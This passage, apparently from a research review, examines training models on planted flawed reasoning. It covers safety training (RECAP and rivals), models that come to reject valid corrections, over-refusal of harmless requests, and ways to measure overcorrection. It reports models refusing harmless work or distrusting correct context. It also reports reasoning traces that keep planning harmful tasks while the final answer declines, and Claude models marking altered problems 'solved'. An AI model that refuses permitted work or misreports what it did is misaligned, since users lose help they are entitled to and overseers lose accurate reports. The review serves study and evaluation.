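|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, ordinary | 1.4 | 0.2 |
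| 8 billion parameters, RECAP | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 14 billion parameters, ordinary | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 14 billion parameters, RECAP | 2.8 | 0.6 |

On both models, RECAP improved the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (d′) and hardly moved the threshold for refusing (c). In the experiment that planted errors only in harmful requests, raising the share of planted errors from 25% to 100% lowered c from 0.50 to 0.14 but left d′ at about 2.2. The extra errors made the model quicker to refuse but no better at judging requests, which fits the general argument about the flawed share.

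The same experiment gives little evidence that planted refusals caused RECAP's better balance. It planted errors in half of the harmful requests and used no planted refusals, but helpfulness was as high as in the main experiment, although the training data also differed. The reward for helping with harmless requests already discourages constant refusal, whether or not the responses to them start with a planted refusal.

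Two other methods also reduce unnecessary refusals. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), these refusals nearly disappeared when the training set grew from 500 to 3,000 examples, probably because the larger set included a wider variety of harmful and harmless requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) has the model produce the bad start itself. It trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model with one reward for exploring a harmful line of reasoning and another for ending with a safe response. The trained model refused fewer ambiguous but harmless requests without becoming less safe.

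### What other teams found

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, rebuilt RECAP from its description and compared it with their method, which uses the model's own errors. A monitoring model checks the reasoning during training and cuts it off where it first becomes unsafe. The model being trained then practises from that point. The method keeps only the latest 256 of these openings, so the errors stay recent. The table gives each model's average over six safety tests and the share of harmless XSTest requests it answered.

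| Model | Safety: ordinary training | Safety: RECAP | Safety: own errors | XSTest: ordinary training | XSTest: RECAP | XSTest: own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 version, 7 billion parameters | 80.2 | 82.6 | 90.9 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 96.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 version, 8 billion parameters | 90.3 | 93.5 | 95.7 | 91.2 | 94.4 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 85.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 96.4 |

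RECAP brought small safety gains on two models and none on the third. On harmless requests, it helped one model and slightly hurt the other two. Zhang and colleagues used a yes-or-no score as the reward, which may explain part of the difference from the original results. Peng and colleagues also got smaller safety gains with such a score, though still about nine points on WildJailbreak.

The contrast is clearer when models have to recover from their own unsafe reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues restarted the 7-billion-parameter model after a short stretch of such reasoning, it reached a safe response 33% of the time after either ordinary training or RECAP, and 65% of the time after practice on its own errors. For Qwen3, the figures were 49% after ordinary training, 46% after RECAP and 88% after practice on its own errors. Only the third model recovered clearly better with RECAP (63%) than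 with ordinary training (52%). Peng and colleagues' near-perfect recovery scores came from tests with another model's reasoning, so the gap is much like the one Wu and colleagues found in arithmetic, where practice on outside errors did little to help a model recover from its own. Zhang and colleagues were testing their own method against a rival they had rebuilt themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

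Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, used RECAP's reward to train two more models, with and without planted openings. Without an unsafe start, planting made little difference to the safety of the final responses. After an unsafe start, planting raised the share of safe responses from 92.7% to 99.0% on the 14-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion-parameter model already scored 99.8% without planting, so planting could add at most 0.2 percentage points.

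They also read the reasoning. After an unsafe start, 99.4% of the smaller RECAP model's final responses were safe, but only 57.8% of its reasoning traces contained a sentence in which the model recognised the harm and acted on it. In the other traces, the model often kept planning the harmful task and then declined it in the final response. Zhou and colleagues call such a mismatch "deceptive", though their measure doesn't show any intent to deceive. The mismatch is a predictable result of rewarding only the final response.

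Their own method, SARA, also rewards safe reasoning, and gives more credit the earlier the model recognises the harm. This raised the 57.8% figure to 75.1%, while the share of safe final responses fell slightly to 97.4%. SARA also answered 91% of the harmless requests on one difficult test, compared with 67% for RECAP. On the larger model, however, RECAP answered slightly more of them, 99.6% against 96.8%.

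In ordinary use, when the models started from the request alone, those that had practised with planted openings were less likely to recognise the harm in their reasoning than those that hadn't. The difference ranged from 4 to 16 percentage points across both models and both rewards. This supports Peng and colleagues' suggestion that too much practice in recovering from bad openings leaves a model with too little practice in making good ones.

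### Judges and model size

Nearly all these scores depend on automated judges. Peng and colleagues had three people check 250 responses. These reviewers rated 92.8% of RECAP's responses safe, compared with 82.0% after ordinary training, and the automated judges gave almost the same figures. Cohen's kappa between the judges and the human majority was 0.76 to 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This check covered safety but not unnecessary refusals, so the evidence on overcorrection is less secure. Zhou and colleagues' helpfulness score also counts any response that isn't a refusal as helpful, even if it is vague or overcautious.

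The models in the training experiments are also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues think that planted openings from other models help less as a model's reasoning improves, and cite the lack of a gain on Qwen3-8B. But Peng and colleagues found a ten-point gain on WildJailbreak with Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family, and using planted reasoning from a Llama model instead of a Qwen model made no difference. Results from two models in one family, trained by different teams, are not enough to show how the method would work on the much larger models that most people use.

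## Whether the training makes models distrust correct context

Training on planted mistakes can make a model worse at using correct context. The clearest evidence is that models rejected most valid corrections after training in which every claim put to them was false. There is less evidence on flawed reasoning prefixes, but models that practised on them gained less from a correct prefix than other models did.

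### When it pays to start again

Suppose a model receives the first part of a solution and can either continue it or ignore it and solve the problem from scratch. Let s_c be its success rate when it continues a sound prefix, s_f its success rate when it continues a flawed one, and s_0 its success rate from scratch. If q is the probability that the prefix is flawed, continuing succeeds with probability

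(1 − q) × s_c + q × s_f

Starting again is better if s_0 is higher than this, which is the case when

q > (s_c − s_0) / (s_c − s_f)

Before Kim and colleagues trained their small reasoning model on prefixes of its own failed attempts, it succeeded 50.3% of the time from the question alone, 70.3% after the first 30% of a correct answer, and 38.3% after the first 30% of a wrong one. At these rates, the model should build on a prefix unless the chance that the prefix is wrong exceeds 62.5% (20.0 / 32.0).

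The rule leaves out that a model can check a prefix and keep the good parts, and that it can't completely ignore text that stays in its context. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spatial reasoning problems along with a user's wrong guess at the answer. Its accuracy fell from 64.9% to 41.3%, although it was free to work out the answer itself. A model that starts again with a bad prefix still in its context may therefore succeed less often than s_0 suggests.

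To apply the rule, a model needs an estimate of q. Bayes' rule gives it in terms of odds:

q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × LR

Here p is the share of prefixes the model has learned to expect to be flawed, and LR (the likelihood ratio) is how often the observed evidence appears in flawed prefixes divided by how often it appears in sound ones. The table shows q for a suspicious-looking prefix (LR = 3) and a reassuring one (LR = 1/3).

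| Flawed share in training | q for a suspicious prefix | q for a reassuring prefix |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 2% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 96% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose starting again is better than continuing when q, the probability that the prefix is flawed, is above 62.5%. A model with a prior estimate of 50% starts again when the prefix looks suspicious and continues when it looks fine. A model with a prior estimate of 90% starts again in both cases. If every prefix in training is flawed, q is 100% however the prefix looks, so the training doesn't reward the model for telling flawed prefixes from sound ones.

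A language model can learn to distrust every prefix without doing this calculation. Reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour earned the most reward in training, and distrusting every prefix works well when nearly all of them are flawed.

The choice of training problems can add to the effect. Kim and colleagues used problems that the model already solved at least 94.5% of the time, with flawed prefixes that cut its success rate to about 50%. Even if a sound prefix guaranteed success, the model would do better by ignoring all prefixes once more than (100 − 94.5) / (100 − 50), or 11%, of them were flawed. On such easy problems, the model loses little by ignoring a correct prefix. If it learns that habit there, it may also ignore correct prefixes on hard problems, where they help much more.

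This argument is weaker when the prefixes come from failed attempts, because some of those prefixes may contain no mistake. The true share of flawed prefixes is then below 100%, and the model is sometimes rewarded for building on correct work.

Models can also keep the sound parts of a flawed prefix. In an example Xu and colleagues published from their DenoiseRL experiments, sixteen game show contestants are split into two tribes of eight, and the model has to find the probability that two contestants who leave are from the same tribe. The prefix describes the tribes correctly but gets the probability for one person wrong. The trained model keeps the tribe sizes but counts pairs instead. It finds that 56 of the 120 possible pairs are from the same tribe, which gives the correct answer of 7/15.

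Still, these prefixes all come from attempts that eventually failed. They probably include more unpromising approaches than ordinary correct work does, so they are a poor substitute for the openings of successful solutions.

### How much a correct start helps after the training

To test whether the training makes models distrust correct context, Kim and colleagues repeated their recovery test with the first 30% of a correct answer instead of a wrong one.

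| Training | Accuracy from the question alone | Accuracy after 30% of a correct answer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 70.3% | 20.0 |
| The same questions, no prefixes | 51.9% | 68.4% | 16.5 |
| New, harder questions | 53.1% | 72.2% | 19.1 |
| Failure prefixes, aiming for 50% success | 53.4% | 65.5% | 12.1 |
| Failure prefixes, all cut halfway | 52.9% | 65.2% | 12.3 |

Both models trained on failure prefixes gained about 12 points, while the untrained model gained 20. The pattern held for every prefix length the researchers tried. A higher starting point doesn't seem to explain the smaller gains, because the model trained on harder questions started at almost the same level and gained 19.1 points.

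Whether this is a good trade depends on how many prefixes are flawed. Compared with the untrained model, the first of the two failure-prefix models does 8.6 points better after a wrong start (46.9% against 38.3%) and 4.8 points worse after a correct one (65.5% against 70.3%). It comes out ahead when

8.6 × q > 4.8 × (1 − q)

which means when more than about 36% of prefixes are flawed. Kim and colleagues didn't calculate this figure, but it follows from their averages. The break-even point is 26% in a comparison with the model trained on the same questions without prefixes, and 39% in a comparison with the model trained on harder questions. If only one prefix in twenty were flawed, the failure-prefix model would succeed 64.6% of the time and the untrained model 68.7%.

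The same averages hint at whether the models became better judges of prefixes or just paid less attention to them. If a model merely paid less attention, the benefit of a correct prefix and the harm of a wrong one should shrink by the same proportion. Compared with the untrained model, the model trained with a 50% target benefited 40% less from correct prefixes and was harmed 46% less by wrong ones, which is close to that pattern. The model whose training prefixes were all cut halfway benefited 39% less but was harmed 73% less, so it seems to have learned something more selective.

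All of these numbers are rough. The test used 131 questions, with one correct and one wrong answer per question for each model. Assuming a plausible standard deviation of 35 points in success rates between questions, each average would have a standard error of about 3 points. Each model also continued its own prefixes, so a model that takes longer to reach the important step would gain less from the first 30% of an answer, even if it didn't distrust it. The averages also don't show whether the models rejected correct steps.

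Kim and colleagues call the trade-off mild. They argue that better recovery outweighs it, because the trained models also did better on ordinary benchmarks.

### Why accuracy from a clean start does not settle the question

Several other studies support that argument. In the DenoiseRL experiments, both models trained on mathematics became more accurate on average when given only the question. The researchers added no separate clean attempts during training, although the planted prefixes started at zero length. Amjith and colleagues saw no drop in performance on clean problems, and concluded that their model had not learned to "expect" errors where there were none.

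These results rule out extreme distrust. A reasoning model constantly builds on its own earlier steps, so one that doubted everything would probably do badly from a clean start too. But a clean start includes no supplied context, so the results don't show how a model treats a user's correct draft or another agent's half-finished work. Amjith and colleagues tested clean starts and flawed openings, but no correct openings. A model that ignored every supplied opening would have done well on both tests.

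Training on corrections can also lower a model's ordinary accuracy. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes a pilot experiment with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. A teacher that could see the solution wrote corrections to wrong openings, and the researchers trained the models to imitate the corrections that reached the right answer. With more of this training, the models got better at predicting corrections they hadn't seen. But they did worse at continuing from a wrong opening than models with only the standard training, and their broader accuracy could also fall. The pilot was small, with at most 25 held-out test questions for each model size.

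### Models trained to resist false claims

Persuasion experiments show how a model can lose trust in correct context while its accuracy from a clean start stays the same. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, asked models multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and safety. If the model answered correctly, a simulated user spent three turns arguing for a wrong answer, and if it answered incorrectly, the user argued for the right one.

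They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by direct preference optimization. One version learned from examples that rewarded giving correct first answers and rejecting false claims. Another learned from the same kinds of examples plus some that rewarded accepting valid corrections.

The table shows the results after three turns. The last two columns give the sensitivity and threshold calculated from the acceptance rates, where rejecting a false claim counts as a hit and rejecting a valid correction counts as a false alarm.

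| Questions and training | Right at first | False claims accepted | Valid corrections accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, none | 37.4% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Knowledge, resist only | 36.5% | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.4 | −1.3 |
| Knowledge, resist and accept | 37.5% | 73.5% | 89.4% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Safety, none | 72.0% | 94.2% | 71.7% | −1.0 | 1.1 |
| Safety, resist only | 90.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.2 | −2.4 |
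| Safety, resist and accept | 89.0% | 14.0% | 70.3% | 1.6 | −0.3 |

On the knowledge questions, the resist-only model went from accepting nearly every claim to rejecting nearly every claim. It did not get better at telling false claims from valid corrections. Its accuracy before any argument fell by less than one point, so a test from a clean start would not have revealed the change. Including clean starts in the training examples did not prevent the change.

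Adding examples of valid corrections to the training made the model accept valid corrections far more readily than false claims on the safety questions, where the untrained model had done the opposite. On the knowledge questions the improvement was small, and the model still accepted most false claims.

The safety figures for valid corrections are less certain than the others because there were few wrong answers to correct. The trained models initially got only about 50 of the test set's roughly 470 safety questions wrong. But a fall from 72% to 1% is too large to attribute to the small sample.

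Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, found the same effect a year earlier. They had two models debate trivia questions, with several alternative replies at each turn, and scored each reply by how many correct answers it contained or led to. Training then favoured the higher-scoring replies. The next table shows accuracy after another speaker proposed a different answer.

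| Model and training | Accuracy when the proposed answer was wrong | Accuracy when the proposed answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 27.1% | 59.2% |
| Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, none | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Balanced training beat resist-only training even at resisting wrong answers, although the larger model's resist-only results varied a lot between runs, and in some runs it ended up refusing to answer questions. A third model, Mistral-7B, was an exception. Resist-only training gave it the best resistance, 64.7% against 53.0% for balanced training, but cut its accuracy when the proposed answer was right from 65.6% to 22.4%.

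The researchers could also predict, with 96% accuracy, whether the balanced 8-billion-parameter model would change its answer, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one. The model was therefore comparing the claims with its stored knowledge, which resist-only training had done little to encourage.

Another of their tests shows how a one-sided measure can mislead. They asked the 70-billion-parameter model "Are you sure?" after each answer. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The resist-only model's accuracy fell by just 0.4 points, but it had started at only 43.9%. The balanced model stayed at about 73%.

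These experiments trained models on conversations in which the false claims came from another speaker rather than from a prefix in the model's own turn, so the results may not fully carry over to reasoning prefixes. But in resist-only training, every claim the model learns to respond to is false, which is the feature that worried us in the argument about q.

Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which is closer to how reasoning models are trained. They trained the models on multiple-choice questions and always planted a wrong answer in the context, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's earlier reply. After this training, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 91.5% on school science questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, compared with 14.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

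Because the planted answer was always wrong, a model could also earn the reward by ruling out whatever the context suggested. Google's small Gemma 2 model may have done this on graduate-level science questions with four options. It scored 33.8% after three wrong replies, almost exactly what it would get by excluding the planted answer and guessing among the other three options. This may be a coincidence, since it scored only 22.2% when the wrong answer came from the user. Planting the right answer would settle the question, because a model that had learned to reject suggestions would then do worse than with no suggestion. But the main experiments tested the trained models only with wrong answers.

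The same danger exists when developers train models to ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages, or to find faults in other models' work. If every page in training hides an attack, or every piece of work contains a fault, the argument implies that the model will see attacks in harmless pages and faults in good work, but this needs to be tested separately.

### What happens when the flawed share changes

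Two studies varied how much correction models saw during imitation training, with different results. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures in which 10% to 90% of the examples began off-topic, admitted the error and then answered properly. A loss mask kept the model from learning the off-topic part. With a larger share of these examples, the model tried to correct itself more often, but the proportion of attempts that improved its response stayed the same. This is as expected if the share of flawed examples changes a model's threshold for attempting a correction but not its skill at correcting, and it matches the effect of planting more unsafe reasoning in safety training.

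*First Try Matters* (2025) found that training on more solutions with corrected mistakes made little difference to a model's accuracy and none to how likely it was to turn a wrong answer into a right one. The researchers collected two solutions to each of about 6,000 mathematics problems, one in which the model had changed a wrong answer to a right one and one in which it had only confirmed a right answer. They then trained models on different proportions of the two.

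The two results are compatible. In the second study, every example included some reflection after an answer, so the training encouraged re-checking regardless of how many examples contained mistakes. In the first, the model stopped to correct itself only in the examples with errors. How often a model re-checks its work may therefore depend more on how many training examples show re-checking than on how many contain a mistake. However, neither measure shows how often a model changed a right answer to a wrong one.

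### Corrections that spread too far

A model can also extend a correct lesson to cases where it doesn't apply. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to misread "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote its own counting tasks, and the researchers trained it on its solutions that matched answers from a copy without the misreading.

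In one run, this worked well on lists that contained the limit itself, where the misreading gives a wrong count. After six rounds of training, 88% of those answers were right. But on lists that didn't contain the limit, where the misreading does no harm, correct answers fell from 37 to 23 out of 50. The model had started to include the next value above the limit, for example counting 17 as a price of at most 16.

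The original mistake was in the model and not in its context, so this isn't overcorrection in the strict sense. It is relevant because nearly all the corrections came from cases where the old habit was wrong. Only four of the 10,924 tasks about such limits used a list without the limit. The new error became more common in all four runs with the correct key. It stayed rare in the comparison runs, where the key contained the same misreading or the training left out tasks of this kind, so the training caused it.

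It is less clear what in the training caused this. It may have happened because the training lacked cases where the old habit was right, or because the reward ignored the reasoning. Of the 840 training solutions that Chauhan and colleagues could analyse, 11% listed a value above the limit and still arrived at the right count. The model may also have learned from the original fine-tuning that the limit is always in the list.

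The researchers tried to test the first explanation by asking the model to write the missing kind of task. In the 2,061 tasks they could check, the model never left the limit out of the list. It often kept the limit in the list and added a sentence saying the limit wasn't there. Developers who ask a model to produce sound examples therefore need to inspect the examples themselves.

### Ways to keep models from overcorrecting

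The most direct way to keep models from distrusting correct context is to include correct contexts in the training mix, and the best evidence for this comes from the persuasion experiments. The resist-only model shows that clean starts are not a substitute. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tried mixing correct and flawed prefixes. In the DenoiseRL experiments, training on correct prefixes alone lowered accuracy, so the proportions probably matter.

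A model usually succeeds after a correct start, and when all its continuations succeed, reinforcement learning with GRPO gets no training signal from them. This is harmless in itself, because the signal returns as soon as the model begins to spoil correct work. But many developers discard such prompts before training or choose prefixes that the model recovers from half of the time, and either practice permanently removes most of the correct contexts. Hard problems are a better source of correct contexts, since Kim and colleagues' untrained model still failed 30% of the time after a correct start.

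**Two-sided planting** means planting errors in opposite directions, as RECAP does with unsafe reasoning and needless refusals. It discourages constant refusal, but every planted opening is still wrong, so it doesn't teach a model to trust a correct one. The balanced persuasion training avoids this problem because some of its claims are true.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), which studies models that answer questions using retrieved documents, argues that fine-tuning a model on answers it already knows teaches it to rely on memory and ignore the documents. Its remedy is to add examples in which the document contradicts the model's memory and the model has to follow the document. On their own, these examples would presumably teach the model to follow false documents too, so they should work best alongside examples in which the document is wrong.

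SCoRe and CIPO penalise a model for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and such changes became rare in mathematics after SCoRe training. But a model can avoid the penalty by never changing anything, which is a particular risk with small models. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that 93% of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong second attempts at programs were nearly identical to its first attempts, compared with 32% for Google's Gemini. A model like that needs a strong reward for successful repairs as well as the penalty.

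**Keeping everything before the mistake** is more precise. *MedEvo* (2026), a method for medical reasoning, splits a failed attempt where the error begins. It keeps the earlier part word for word, adds a hint, and has the same model write up to five new endings until one is acceptable. The model then trains on an example that changes only the flawed part. The method needs a reliable way to find the first error, and it still provides no examples in which the whole context is correct.

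Instructing the model is the simplest option, but it did little in the one direct comparison. Tan and colleagues told the untrained model to accept correct information and be wary of incorrect information. On knowledge questions, it still accepted 94.8% of false claims, compared with 96.7% without the instruction. On safety questions, the instruction raised acceptance of valid corrections from 71.7% to 87.3% and lowered acceptance of false claims from 94.2% to 81.1%. Balanced training lowered acceptance of false claims much further.

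## How to measure overcorrection

A test that contains only flawed contexts can't detect overcorrection, and an average over flawed and sound contexts can hide it. Suppose a developer compares model A with model B, a version of A with extra training on planted mistakes. Model A overrides 60% of flawed contexts and 10% of sound ones, while B overrides 80% and 24%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on flawed and sound contexts, rises from 75% to 78%. Sensitivity (d′) is about 1.5 for both models, but the threshold (c) falls from 0.51 to −0.07. This means B mainly needs less evidence before it objects, and is hardly any better at telling flawed contexts from sound ones.

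Now suppose both models work through 1,000 contexts, of which 50 are flawed. Model A correctly overrides 30 flawed contexts and wrongly overrides 95 sound ones. Model B correctly overrides 40 and wrongly overrides 228, so the training has produced 10 more correct overrides and 133 more false ones. The share of right decisions falls from 88.5% to 76.2%, and the share of overrides that are correct falls from 24% to 15%. B makes more right decisions than A only if more than about 41% of contexts are flawed.

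### Counting the answers that change

Early tests of self-correction had a model review its own answer and compared its accuracy before and after. Huang and colleagues ran such a test in 2023 without giving the models any outside feedback. The models often did worse after the review, according to *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

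The change in accuracy is the share of answers that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong. These shares are hard to compare between models, because a model that initially gets 95% of its answers right can correct at most 5% of them.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, therefore use two conditional rates. The confidence level (CL) is the chance that a right answer is still right after review, and the critique score (CS) is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If the accuracy before review is a, the accuracy afterwards is

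a × CL + (1 − a) × CS

On school mathematics problems, review raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 71.0% to 78.1% but lowered that of GPT-4 Turbo from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo was still less likely than Llama to change a right answer to a wrong one, with a CL of 96.8% against 91.7%. But it had so many right answers that spoiling 3.2% of them lowered its accuracy by 3.0 points, while correcting 23.9% of its few wrong answers raised it by only 1.5.

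They also varied the wording of the review prompt for Llama. The table shows the results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Changing a wrong answer on BoolQ always produces the right one, so sensitivity and threshold can be calculated directly from CS and CL.

| Prompt | Right answers kept (CL) | Wrong answers corrected (CS) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | 86.0% | 29.8% | 0.55 | 0.81 |
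| Encourages confidence | 96.1% | 8.9% | 0.42 | 1.55 |
| Tells the model to look for errors | 54.6% | 62.3% | 0.43 | −0.10 |

The wording changed the threshold a lot but sensitivity very little. With the error-seeking prompt, the model corrected twice as many wrong answers as with the neutral one, but by the formula above, its accuracy fell from 62.3% before review to 57.5% after. A developer who looked only at the critique score would have chosen the worst of the three prompts. Fine-tuning did better. When Yang and colleagues trained models on a mixture of right and wrong first answers, each followed by the right final answer, both rates were higher than after ordinary fine-tuning.

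### Scores for finding mistakes

Other tests separate finding a mistake from repairing it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had models read complete solutions to mathematics problems and either name the first wrong step or report that there was none. Twelve language models wrote the solutions, so the mistakes are natural, and people with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled them. The set has 2,221 flawed solutions and 1,179 sound ones. The score is the harmonic mean

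2EC / (E + C)

where E is the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and C is its accuracy on sound ones. A model that finds a mistake in every solution has a C of 0 and therefore scores 0, whereas its balanced accuracy could be as high as 50%. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9% in 2024 and GPT-4o scored 61.9%, though both models are now far out of date.

The harmonic mean penalises extreme suspicion but doesn't measure sensitivity. If we don't require models to name the step, model A scores 72% and model B 78%. This 6-point gap is twice their gap in balanced accuracy, because the harmonic mean favours models whose two accuracies are similar.

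Researchers on grammar correction usually consider a false correction worse than a missed mistake. The organisers of a well-known 2014 competition, the CoNLL shared task, therefore adopted the F0.5 score. It comes from the general formula

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

with β set to 0.5. Precision, P, is the share of the model's corrections that are right, and recall, R, is the share of mistakes that it corrects. A β below 1 gives precision more weight. The next table applies these scores to the two models, counting every override of a flawed context as a right correction.

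| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed contexts overridden | 60% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 78% |
| Harmonic mean | 72% | 78% |
| F0.5 when half of contexts are flawed | 79% | 78% |
| F0.5 when 5% of contexts are flawed | 27% | 18% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.53 | 1.55 |

Of these scores, only F0.5 favours A. Its value depends heavily on the flawed share, so F0.5 scores from tests with different flawed shares aren't comparable. Publishing the hit rate and the false-alarm rate is better, because readers can then calculate any of these scores for the flawed share they expect.

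### Recovery tests that have no sound contexts

Silver and colleagues tested how well seven models recover from mistakes inserted into their reasoning. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model introduced a mistake, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and the first model continued. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B both solved 96.4% of school mathematics problems from scratch. After a mistake was inserted, DeepSeek-R1 still solved 89.3%, but Llama solved only 43.1%.

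No test had the models continue an unaltered opening, and the results for QwQ, a reasoning model, show why one is needed. QwQ solved 66.4% of problems when the altered opening was its own, but only 24.0% when another model had written it. The researchers think QwQ is less likely to start checking its work when it continues text in an unfamiliar style. A test with a correct opening in the same style would have shown how much of the loss came from the style and how much from the mistake.

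*Self-Correction Bench* doesn't include sound contexts either: all 2,047 items in its three main datasets contain a mistake. Its blind spot score is

1 − M / U

where M is the model's success rate when the mistake is in its own turn and U is its success rate when the same mistake is in the user's message. Fourteen models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3%. But "Wait" might also lead a model to abandon a right answer, and a test with no right answers in the context can't detect that.

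A ratio like this can also improve for the wrong reason. After fine-tuning on examples with corrections, the blind spot of Llama 3.1 8B on very simple questions fell from 83% to 9%. Part of that improvement came from U falling from 79.7% to 67.8%. If U had stayed the same, the blind spot would have been 22%, still a large improvement.

Final answers alone don't show how a model recovered. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted wrong sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of four models. On school mathematics problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer without correcting the mistake in their reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, recovered openly in 42.7% of cases. A test that looked for phrases such as "I made a mistake" would have missed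 most of the R1 models' recoveries.

This silent recovery was rare with natural mistakes. When the models' own reasoning had led to a wrong result, they gave the right final answer in at most 11% of cases. In *Self-Correction Bench*, models likewise caught only 4% to 11% of their own mistakes, even when the mistakes were moved to the user's message. Scores on planted mistakes are therefore a poor guide to how often models recover in ordinary use.

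### Tests with matched sound and flawed contexts

Kim and colleagues had models continue from both correct and wrong openings, which is a better way to measure overcorrection. But the two openings came from different attempts, so they differed in more than the mistake. Some newer tests use matched pairs instead.

*RPCBench* (2026) uses pairs of recommendation requests that are identical except that one contains a faulty premise. Across 400 pairs, eleven models objected to 49.5% of the flawed requests and only 0.55% of the sound ones. Pooling the models gives a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about 1.3. These models objected much too rarely, so training that lowered their threshold a little might well be worthwhile.

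The benchmark's paired score, 49.05%, is the share of pairs in which a model objects to the flawed version and accepts the sound one. It is useful for detecting models that object to everything, but like the harmonic mean, it depends on the threshold. Assuming responses to the two versions are independent, model A would score 54% and model B 61%.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a sound version and a flawed one. In one pair, a beam rests on a surface that can push it up but can't hold it down. In the sound version, a gauge shows the left end lifting by 3.49 mm, which agrees with the mechanics, while in the flawed version it shows the end moving down by 2.84 mm, which is impossible. A model could mark each problem "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn that some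 problems were flawed.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems, and all models except gpt-oss-120b rarely rejected sound ones. gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems and 14 sound ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. On the flawed problems alone, it would have ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, which rejected seven. The other 13 models named the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

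The results also depended on how models could report a flaw. Three recent Claude models failed to reject 12 flawed problems between them. In all 12 responses the model pointed out the flaw, and in 11 it then solved a corrected version and marked the original "solved". Yang and Wang retested four models, replacing the label "cannot solve" with "flawed" and having the models explain the defect. Three rejected significantly more flawed problems, but three also solved fewer sound ones.

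A developer can decide in advance how many false alarms are acceptable. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) describes a critic for a system that sets up physics simulations from written instructions. To pass, the critic had to catch at least 10 of 12 planted defects, approve at least 11 of the 12 matching valid inputs unchanged, and change nothing but the defects. It caught all 12 defects, which would have been a perfect score on a test with only flawed inputs, but it failed the test as a whole, so the researchers left it out of their main results.

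### A test protocol

No existing test covers everything that matters for models trained on planted mistakes. A fuller test would work as follows:

1. **Write a sound and a flawed version of each context.** They should differ only in the mistake. If a program or another model edits the flawed version, it should also make a harmless edit to the sound one, so that signs of editing don't give the mistake away. Someone also has to check every step of the sound version. On the hardest problems in *ProcessBench*, 52% of the solutions with a right final answer contained a wrong step.
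2. **Use natural mistakes as well as planted ones.** The models that Wu and colleagues trained flagged most planted mistakes but often missed natural ones. The natural mistakes should come both from the trained model and from other models, and a corrected copy of each can serve as the sound version.
3. **Keep some kinds of mistake out of the training.** A model that has practised on calculation slips could face misread questions, missing conditions and false premises.
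4. **Include sound contexts that look wrong.** For example, in a group of 23 people it is more likely than not that two share a birthday. Unusual but valid methods are also good material. If all the sound contexts are obviously right, even a very suspicious model will accept them, just as players of Bad News kept trusting headlines that everyone knew to be true.
5. **Vary the flawed share.** Developers can train several versions of a model on different shares and give them all the same test.
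6. **Record what the model does with the context.** It may repair the wrong step, start again, announce a mistake without fixing it, reach the right answer without comment, or build on the mistake. On sound contexts, a check that ends with the model keeping the step is different from a change to the step.
7. **Count tokens separately for sound and flawed contexts.** A model that re-checks every sound step may do no harm to its answers but still cost twice as much to run.
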